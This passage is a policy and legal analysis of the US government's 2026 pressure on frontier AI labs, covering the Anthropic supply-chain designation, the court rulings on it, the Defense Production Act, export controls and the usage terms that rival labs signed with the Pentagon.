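The government delayed OpenAI's next model even though the company had signed an agreement with the Pentagon. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the government. Axios reported that OpenAI had called the government's reviews of its model unsustainable.

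Those reviews grew out of an executive order that Trump signed on June 2. According to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026), the order directed national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations, and to design a process for labs to submit unreleased models voluntarily. Labs could give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with it to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The stated purpose of the process was to address cyber risk, which was therefore probably the reason for limiting GPT-5.6.

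How voluntary this is depends on what happens to a lab that declines. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points to a clause in the order that disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Yet the June episode showed what the government could do without a licensing requirement. In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process.

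Officials are unlikely to state the reputation motive much more openly than Kessler did in that answer. He maintained that the risk was real and was not saying that he had restricted Anthropic to frighten the other labs, but he expected them to have noticed. In Kreps and Wilson's terms, labs no longer had to guess whether the government was willing to fight.

The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it "voluntary" in name only. Secrecy also has a drawback for the government. A lab that cannot see the rules cannot tell whether it is being treated like its competitors, and after February, Anthropic in particular would want to know.

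### The NSA's cryptography request

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported in December that the government had also asked labs to pause research on mathematics that could help break encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on it, and private talks had been going on since the summer. The labs had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

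One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. That fear is unrelated to limits on what the US government may do with a model. The three labs also had very different relations with the Pentagon, so political punishment is an unlikely explanation.

The labs responded publicly on December 5. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

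It is uncertain whether the labs paused anyway. VandeHei wrote on December 6 that it was unclear if all of them had. A day later, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had. The labs could have paused despite their joint statement, since a company can defend research in public while suspending it at the government's request. Even if they did pause, that would not show that the request was coercive. The labs may have shared the worry about theft, and the White House promoted their statement on social media.

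The next step may be more coercive. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA was considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and demanding a first look at findings. The agency was also weighing ways to limit what commercial AI users could discover about weak algorithms.

### Ahead of rivals, or merely at the frontier

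Between February and December, the government moved from demanding fewer limits on its own use of AI to demanding more limits on everyone else's. These demands are consistent, since a government that sees a model as a weapon will want to use it freely and keep it from others. The Pentagon's demand in February depended on the capability gap and the access lead, because it mattered whether another lab's model could replace Claude. The later demands depended mostly on the models' absolute capability. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models first, but it restricted OpenAI's within two weeks, and by December three labs had received much the same request.

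A lab therefore cannot escape the second kind of pressure by falling slightly behind. Its capabilities would have to be well below the level officials consider dangerous, which may be far behind the frontier.

The timing also differs, because a government that wants to use a model can wait for rivals to catch up, while one that fears it has reason to act before release. The threat of coercion fades in the first case as rivals catch up. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 chips or more but a few chips can run it afterward, and that nobody can easily prove to another country that every copy is gone. Barnett is concerned with catastrophic risks and proposes limits on training at every lab, which go much further than anything Lutnick did. The reasoning still helps explain why officials who were relaxed about AI regulation in 2025 were holding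 back individual releases a year later.

Anthropic kept its two bans under both kinds of pressure because it was willing to lose the Pentagon's business. Nothing in the record suggests that its lead deterred Hegseth. The lead may have helped afterward by giving other agencies a reason to keep talking to Anthropic even though the president had told them to drop it.

Pre-release review could matter more to future disputes over safety terms than the export controls did, because it gives the government some control over the leading lab's lead. The top labs are probably less than three months apart, so a 30-day delay for the leader would use up at least a third of its lead, and no one would have to mention autonomous weapons or surveillance. If every lab waits the same 30 days, their order doesn't change, but because the framework is secret, only the government can be sure that they all do.

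## Which coercive powers can the US government lawfully use?

The US government can refuse to buy from a lab because of the lab's restrictions, and under the D.C. Circuit's September ruling it can also shut the lab out of military supply chains. It cannot forbid defense contractors from doing unrelated business with the lab. No court has ruled on whether it can force a lab to supply a model without restrictions.

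### Declining to buy

The government needs no special power to refuse to buy from a lab. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government, like a private business, may choose whom it deals with and on what terms. The Pentagon can therefore make "any lawful use" a condition of its contracts and turn away a lab that rejects that condition. But this gives the Pentagon no say over how the lab trains its models or what the lab sells to others.

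The First Amendment limits the government's reasons for refusing to buy from a company. In a 1996 case about a trash hauler who had criticized a Kansas county board, the Supreme Court held that contractors have some protection against losing government work because of their speech. Courts weigh that protection against the government's interests as a customer. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional. Judge Rita Lin thought earlier cases had settled that it would be.

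A lab therefore has weak grounds to sue if the Pentagon rejects it for refusing a contract clause, but much stronger grounds if officials put in writing that they disliked its interviews.

### Two supply chain laws

Exclusion goes further than declining to buy because it also stops other companies from using the lab's products in their work for the agency. Hegseth relied on two statutes with similar wording:

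| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense bill for 2011 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | The defense secretary | Heads of federal agencies |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
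| Notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required, but urgency can delay it |
| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | Upheld on September 25, 2026, 2–1 |

Both laws let officials exclude a product but not order the supplier to change it, so officials can use them to influence a lab's restrictions or training only by threatening to exclude its product.

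Neither law seems to have been tested much in court before this dispute. On March 2, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) predicted in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the designation "will not stick". Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The prediction was right about one statute and, so far, wrong about the other.

### Judge Lin's ruling

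Lin read the older law as aimed at covert attacks on military systems. Congress passed it because global supply chains had made those systems easier to compromise, and the Pentagon's own instructions attributed the danger to foreign intelligence, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term, and in Lin's view, being stubborn or asking awkward questions does not make a supplier an adversary.

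The government's explanation also changed during the case. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the danger of a compromised update. The government eventually accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument against Anthropic in particular was that it did not trust the company.

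The Pentagon had also skipped several safeguards. Its rules require the undersecretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating with the company. Hegseth was required to explain to congressional committees which milder measures he had considered, but he sent them six identical letters without that explanation.

Lin also ruled against the government on constitutional grounds. She found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the measures, and that the government had not shown it would have taken them otherwise. She also found that the government had violated due process by damaging the company's reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work without first giving it a chance to respond. For the due process ruling, she relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which required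 similar notice before the government labeled Hesai a "Chinese military company".

Her ruling covered Trump's order to civilian agencies as well as Hegseth's measures. But she did not require any agency to use Claude, and she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act while it considered the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges thought that having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war would be worse than Anthropic's financial losses.

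Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, who formed the majority in September, seemed to side with the government at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work".

The majority's decision depended on the word "manipulate". Under the 2018 act, a supply chain risk exists if anyone might stop a product from working by manipulating how it is built or run, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. They did not doubt that Anthropic meant well, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

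This reading also made Anthropic's main technical defense less useful. The company said it had no way to reach a deployed model. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

The majority rejected the constitutional claims. They agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. They also thought the need for speed justified notifying Anthropic only after excluding it. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, considered the company's response and upheld its decision on June 3. The majority said that even if the urgency finding was wrong, the error was harmless because Anthropic had since made its case to the Pentagon and lost.

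The Pentagon could also make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude in search of a milder solution. This makes the act much easier to use, since a large department can nearly always say that a detailed review would be slow.

The majority's reasoning could apply beyond Anthropic's two contractual bans, because the majority also relied on refusals that Anthropic had trained into Claude. Other labs train their models to refuse some requests too. A lab could accept "any lawful use" and still worry that a refusal during an operation would count as manipulation. The act gives the Pentagon no power to order retraining, but the ruling gives labs that sell to the military a reason to retrain their models.

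### How both rulings can stand

Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older law's narrower definition. The older law covers subversion by "an adversary", while the 2018 act covers manipulation by "any person", so conduct can fall under the 2018 act without falling under the older law. Lin could not have struck down an exclusion under the 2018 act, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review those. The D.C. Circuit's decision does not bind Lin, because her court is in a different circuit.

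In practice, the Pentagon is allowed to keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work on them, but it is not allowed to enforce the older designation. Civilian agencies are not allowed to carry out Trump's blanket order.

The two courts still disagree about why the government acted. Michael's memorandum was central to the government's defense of both designations, but Lin found retaliation even in the formal designation and the D.C. Circuit found none. Their due process rulings are also hard to reconcile, because Lin found no emergency and the D.C. Circuit accepted that there was one. A higher court may have to settle both points.

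### Henderson's dissent and the rehearing petition

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, because the words around it include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On her reading, it excludes "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

The majority's reading has some support in the text, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "an adversary" in the earlier law. But Henderson's reading better explains why Congress listed sabotage and malice, since those words would add very little if every deliberate limit on a product were manipulation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

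Henderson also warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The warning matters most for a lab already doing classified work, because it has more to lose than a lab that never took the contract. It also applies to future demands, because the majority's definition does not limit a future secretary to the clause the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept, which allowed any lawful use.

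The warning may overstate how automatic a designation would be. An agency head must still find in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that milder measures are not reasonably available. The majority also relied on facts particular to Anthropic, including confusion over whether its terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. But after this ruling, a supplier cannot count on a court to examine the agency head's findings closely.

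On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the panel let the Pentagon act without any prior process and despite plain evidence of retaliation (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). It also says the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

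*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably grant the petition, which was apparently still undecided when Morse wrote on November 20. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Those cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but not how often it denies petitions for rehearing. Full-court rehearings are rare, so the prediction deserves some caution.

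### Banning contractors' other business

Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic went beyond both statutes. It would have covered a missile maker using Claude to answer customer emails.

The government conceded to the district court that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban. Its lawyers argued that Judge Lin should disregard the ban because he plainly lacked the power to impose it. She disagreed, noting that the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by not hiring companies that disobeyed. The government had also refused to agree to an injunction against it.

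The government has fared worst in court with this power, but a lawful exclusion can have some of the same effect. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Because a contractor may not know which of its programmers used Claude on code that ended up in a military system, dropping Claude everywhere could be cheaper than tracing where it was used.

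### Compelling supply under the Defense Production Act

The government could use the Defense Production Act to force a lab to keep supplying it. The act lets the president require companies to accept and perform contracts he considers necessary for national defense, ahead of their other customers. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual can go to prison for up to a year. The fine would be too small to deter a frontier lab, but the government can also ask a court to order compliance.

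Hegseth threatened to use the act but never did, so nobody has tested it against a lab's restrictions. How far it reaches probably depends on what the government orders.

The government would have its strongest legal case if it ordered more of an existing model on its existing terms. Anthropic already sold Claude Gov for national defense, and the Defense Production Act is meant to let the government put military orders ahead of commercial ones, such as a bank's.

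An order for the same model without the two bans is harder to judge. It would require no engineering, since the bans existed only in the contract. But the Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale", provided the supplier treats customers alike. Anthropic could point out that its Pentagon policy had always included both bans. The government could reply that the phrase covers terms such as payment and delivery, not how a buyer uses the product. It could also try to rewrite the regulation. The act does not clearly settle who is right.

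The government's case would be weakest if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to refuse less. The same regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, and a retrained model is arguably a new item. But the act covers anyone the president finds "capable" of performing a contract, and Anthropic is surely capable of training such a model. Anthropic might also argue that forcing it to rewrite Claude's principles would be compelled speech, a question courts have not decided for AI training.

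Past uses of the act do not resolve this. During the Vietnam War the government used it to buy Agent Orange, a herbicide made to a formula the military prescribed. That suggests the act lets the government set specifications, though the manufacturers already made the ingredients. In 2020 Trump used the act to order ventilators from General Motors, which did not normally make them. But the company was already preparing to build them with a specialist manufacturer, so the order does not show what happens when a company refuses. In 2023 President Biden used the act to make AI labs report on powerful models, which is a much smaller burden than changing them, and Trump revoked that order in 2025.

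The act also excludes contracts of employment. The president could order Anthropic to do the work, but he could not use the act to stop its engineers from resigning. A lab whose staff joined because of its principles might comply slowly or badly, even if its managers wanted to obey.

### What the steel seizure case adds

If the act did not cover what a president wanted to do, the president might claim power to do it without the act. The main obstacle is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman expected a strike to stop steel production and ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled against him, 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized this order.

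At the time, the Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property under certain conditions. Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met those conditions and called the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953, so a president who wanted to seize a lab's models today would have less help from the act than Truman had.

Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence gives the usual test for presidential power. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. Congress has probably authorized an order for more copies of Claude Gov. It has probably authorized an order to retrain Claude only if a court reads the act broadly. Since Congress has set out when and how the government can compel supply, a court could treat an order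 outside those limits as defying Congress.

But *Youngstown* did not help Anthropic much against Trump's February order. The company argued that he had no authority to order every agency to stop using Claude, but it mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing. Lin held that it had not shown he clearly exceeded his constitutional powers, though on other grounds she blocked agencies from carrying out the order. *Youngstown* protects better against a president who seizes a company's product than against one who tells his own agencies to stop using it.

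In June Trump tried a less drastic way to keep models available. Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. This addresses one of the Pentagon's stated reasons for excluding Anthropic, the fear that a lab might interfere with a working system. Stopping a supplier from changing a model also demands much less than making it remove a restriction the model has always had.

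### Export controls

Export controls can do more damage than a military exclusion because they can interrupt a lab's commercial business. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for technology with both civilian and military uses. The controls can cover sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States, which is why the June order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

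Officials cannot use this power to force a lab to supply the Pentagon or to remove a ban from a domestic contract. But they can attach conditions to a license. In principle they could also informally ask for looser military terms in return for approval, although nothing in the public record shows that they did so in June. Conditions on training would more naturally require stronger safeguards against foreign misuse, so one department could ask a lab for fewer refusals while another asks for more.

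Legal challenges are difficult because Congress exempted most decisions under the export law from the usual rules for court review of agency actions. A lab could still bring constitutional claims, including a claim that the government retaliated against it for its speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code and allowed a challenge to export rules to continue. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are harder to defend as expression because people cannot read them the way they read code. Commerce withdrew the June order within weeks, and no court appears to have ruled on its legality.

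### What changes in the next negotiation

The September ruling lowers the Pentagon's expected cost of coercion, *k*, if it uses the 2018 act. Officials now have a favorable precedent and know that an exclusion can stay in force while a supplier sues. They also know what to avoid, because Lin drew heavily on the public insults, the missing explanations and Hegseth's threat to call Anthropic both essential and dangerous. A more careful official could exclude a lab for the same refusal and leave much less evidence of retaliation.

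In the earlier example, the government loses 10 from the restriction, *k* is 2, and the lab gives in with probability *q* of 50%. Coercion is then worthwhile when the lab's effective lead is between 4 and 16. If *k* falls to 1, the range widens to between 2 and 18. When coercion is less burdensome, the government has reason to threaten labs it barely needs, as well as some it needs a great deal.

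The effect on *q* is less clear. Henderson's replacement supplier would take the threat more seriously than Anthropic could have in February, when many lawyers expected it to fail in court. But the lawful threat is also smaller, because Anthropic's forecast of billions in lost revenue assumed that the contractor ban and the government-wide order would both last, and Lin blocked them. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had grown during the case. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had limited the damage, but another lab might still conclude from it that it could survive a refusal.

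If the smaller threat reduced *q* to 40% while *k* stayed at 1, coercion would be worthwhile for leads between 2.5 and 15. Compared with before the rulings, the risk of coercion would then be lower for a lab with a lead of 16 and higher for one with a lead of 3. A lab that depends on defense contractors would probably have a much higher *q* than one that sells mainly to the public, so the same ruling could lead the first to comply but not the second.

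Neither court ordered the Pentagon to buy anything. If the full D.C. Circuit sided with Anthropic, the company would regain the chance to compete for military work, but the Pentagon could still require "any lawful use" and choose a lab that accepted that term.

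## Did rivals undercut the restrictions, and was it a race to the bottom?

Within about nine weeks, three rival labs accepted the "any lawful use" standard that Anthropic had refused. xAI had signed by February 23, 2026, OpenAI signed on February 27, and Google signed on April 27. Competition explains part of this, but xAI apparently had no objection to begin with, and OpenAI had been loosening its military policies since 2024 and Google since 2025.

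### A game between two labs

Suppose two labs with equally good models want a government contract worth 10. If both keep a restriction, or both drop it, they split the contract. If only one drops it, that lab gets the whole contract. Dropping the restriction costs a lab 4, which is its stake, *r*, in the earlier model. The table gives one lab's result for each choice its rival might make:

| Rival's choice | Lab keeps | Lab drops | Lab keeps, with a reward of 2 |
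|---|---|---|---|
| Rival keeps | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Rival drops | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Without the reward, the two labs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by dropping the restriction, whatever the other does, so both drop it and get 1 each instead of the 5 each they would have got by keeping it.

Now suppose customers or employees give a lab a reward worth 2 for keeping the restriction. Keeping it is then better in both rows, so both labs keep it. The government can reverse this by punishing refusal. A penalty of 3 would lower the last column to 4 and −1, so both labs would drop the restriction.

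The reward also fails to protect the public if one adequate supplier has no objection to the use. Dropping the restriction does that supplier no harm, so it gets 10 if it is the only one to drop the restriction and at most 7 if it keeps it. The other lab can keep its restriction and collect its reward of 2, but the government still gets an unrestricted model.

The prize of 10 must be mostly later business and good relations with the government, because the Pentagon committed only about $2 million to each lab at signing in 2025.

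### Earlier models of an AI race

The worry that competition could make AI less safe predates these contracts. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is 0 if teams don't care who wins and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

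When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. More teams make close races more likely. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Halving the enmity reduces the two-team risk to 42%.

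In this model, a team's lead limits how cautious it can be, much as *g* limits the restrictions a lab can get a government to accept. The comparison is loose because caution slows a team down in the race, whereas a ban on mass surveillance does not slow the training of the next model. Every team in the race also wants to avoid a disaster, which restrains the ones behind. Nothing similar restrains a lab that sees no harm in a use the leader refuses.

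Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, described the problem as one of collective action, in which all companies would be better off cooperating but each expects to gain by defecting. They identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely: companies trust one another to cooperate, gain a lot when everyone cooperates, lose little by cooperating alone, gain little by defecting alone, and lose a lot when everyone defects. They expected close competition between the leading companies to make the problem worse. The top labs are now probably within three months of one another.

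A lab's trust in its rival makes no difference in the table above, because dropping the restriction is better even for a lab that is certain its rival will keep it. Trust would matter if the public punished a lab only for dropping the restriction alone. Suppose this backlash lowers that lab's payoff by 2, with no other reward or penalty. A lab that drops the restriction alone then gets 4, less than the 5 it gets if both labs keep it, but a lab whose rival has dropped the restriction still does better by dropping it too. Each lab should therefore keep the restriction only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

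Information about rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what it covers. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams generally take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. Askell and colleagues argued that companies build trust by being open about their intentions and actions. The labs are badly placed on both counts, because anyone can compare their models within days of a release, while most of their Pentagon terms are secret. OpenAI wrote in March that the Pentagon planned a working group with frontier labs and cloud providers. That might help the labs understand one another's positions, although the Pentagon, which is their customer, would run the group.

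Competition like this doesn't always harm the public. Askell and colleagues pointed out that a price war is also a collective action problem for companies, but mostly benefits consumers. The Pentagon could reasonably see competition over usage terms the same way, since it takes away suppliers' say over military operations, which voters never gave them. Competition is more likely to do harm when people outside the deal bear the consequences, as Americans under surveillance or civilians near an autonomous weapon would here. Whether looser terms amount to a race to the bottom therefore depends on how well the law already protects those people.

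### What the rivals signed

OpenAI published extracts from its February agreement and from language it added in March. The terms of Google's agreement come mainly from reporting by The Information, and eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quoted some of the wording. According to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), the deal includes API access, which lets a customer's own software call the model. Much less is public about the other companies:

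| | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Others announced May 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | February 27; new language March 2 | April 27 | By February 23 | By May 1 |
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful purpose | All lawful use | "Lawful operational use" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No deliberate surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance | Not public | Not public |
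| Autonomous weapons | Not where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without human oversight | Not public | Not public |
| Technical safeguards | OpenAI controls them | Google helps adjust them on request | Not public | Not public |
| Deployment | Cloud only | Includes API access | Classified systems | Classified networks |
| Lab staff | Cleared engineers and researchers | Not public | Not public | Not public |
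| Oversight section in released papers | Present but blacked out | None | None | No papers released |

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which announced the eight May agreements, praised developers who allow "the full and effective use of their capabilities" but did not include the contract wording. In July, Senator Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the full text and whether all eight companies had the same terms. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not publicly released a model. Several of the other companies, including Nvidia and Oracle, mainly sell chips or cloud services, so their agreements are weak evidence of how frontier labs behave under pressure.

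### Does "any lawful use" override the other clauses?

OpenAI's contract adds little to the Pentagon's existing duties on autonomous weapons. It stops the company's system from independently directing them only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. The Pentagon's directive requires that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Warren asked how the department decides what is appropriate. She also noted that no law bans lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI says, however, that a later change of policy would not loosen the contract's restriction.

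OpenAI's original surveillance clause was similar. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" existing legal authorities. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) collects several objections. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that words like "unconstrained" do not amount to a complete prohibition. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, wrote that "every bad intelligence scandal in the last 30 years had a legal memo" claiming compliance with the laws OpenAI cited.

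The language OpenAI announced on March 2 goes further and prohibits deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. Legal experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) say existing law lets agencies buy such data and analyze it with AI. The new language therefore seems to forbid something the law allows. OpenAI also said that the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use its services.

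The ban still has gaps. It covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so it may not apply when an analyst collects Americans' data while looking for something else. It also begins with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could use to argue that it bans only what the law already bans. The new wording may not have been final when OpenAI announced it, since SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) relayed a report on March 3 that the two sides had not yet formally signed it. OpenAI later told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflects its public red lines, but that does not establish whether the agreement includes the March wording.

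If it does, the Pentagon accepted a limit from OpenAI much like one it had just refused from Anthropic. The limits were not identical, because Anthropic would not delete a phrase about analyzing "bulk acquired data", which could cover far more than the deliberate tracking of Americans. They were also presented differently. OpenAI first accepted "all lawful purposes", and the Pentagon then stated how it understood one limit on those purposes. This let officials say they had kept their policy, which is the kind of face-saving interpretation Schelling described.

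Google's language is weaker. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". In a contract, "should not" is usually weaker than "shall not", and the exception for human oversight could be read as allowing even mass surveillance if somebody oversees it. Google also has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

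Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that Google's deal lacks even the partial surveillance guarantee in OpenAI's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that other clauses could undermine the published ones.

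Google claims much the same principles as OpenAI. A Google spokesperson told Axios, in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), that the company remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The companies differ more in what they can do if the Pentagon disagrees with them about a particular use.

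### Who controls the safeguards?

OpenAI relied less on contractual bans than on control over its technology. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, argued that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway". Glover quoted her as saying that the Pentagon was happy for OpenAI to build its models as it liked and to let them refuse requests, and that it objected only to a company governing military operations through a usage policy. If so, OpenAI gave up the kind of limit the Pentagon disliked and kept a kind it would tolerate.

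Google's agreement two months later makes that tolerance look less secure. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Google agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Bullock reads this as a duty to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use. Either the Pentagon had started asking for more by April, or it had always wanted this and OpenAI bargained harder than Google.

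Running models only in the cloud is a weaker protection than it seems. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which its contract does not allow. But Glover cites a source who told The Verge that much of the work leading up to a strike, such as identifying and tracking targets, happens in the cloud. Mass surveillance involves so much data that it would almost have to run there too. A Google researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to run on something like a drone. For now, the cloud-only rule mainly excludes a use that is impractical, though it would matter more if capable models became small enough to run on such devices.

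OpenAI also presents its security-cleared staff as a safeguard. According to contract papers obtained by The Intercept, however, the job of engineers embedded with the military is to help government employees set up and use the system, including at combatant commands. These engineers might notice misuse, but their daily work would be making the product more useful to the customer. OpenAI says separate safety researchers will also be involved.

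The blacked-out "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's papers may give those people real authority. The Intercept found no such section in the papers for Google or xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' agreements covering classified networks, so this does not show that the two companies have no oversight.

### The "minimal refusal rates" papers

Mulligan's claim that the Pentagon did not ask OpenAI to change how its models behave also seems inconsistent with one of the released papers. Contract version P00003 includes work on "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security uses that have "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

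OpenAI maintains that this was a draft and that it never agreed to the phrase. A Pentagon spokesman told The Intercept that the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. His denial is narrower, because it would still be true if an earlier contract, since replaced, had contained the phrase.

There is some reason to doubt these denials. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. The government's lawyer did not withdraw the initial confirmation that this was the signed version until after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The lawyer later promised to send the correct version.

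A filing mistake is still plausible, since a draft of P00003 and the signed version could carry the same number. The later agreement of February 27 has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text. Releasing that text and the correct P00003 would probably settle the matter.

Even if OpenAI had agreed to the phrase, its effect would depend on which requests it covered. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, so a model for military planning has to refuse less. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". But a lab could train a model to discuss targeting and still refuse to help design a nerve agent. The paper does not specify which refusals the Pentagon wanted to minimize.

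### Race or selection?

A government can get unrestricted models by moving its business to labs whose terms were already loose. This is selection rather than a race to the bottom, because no lab has to change its terms.

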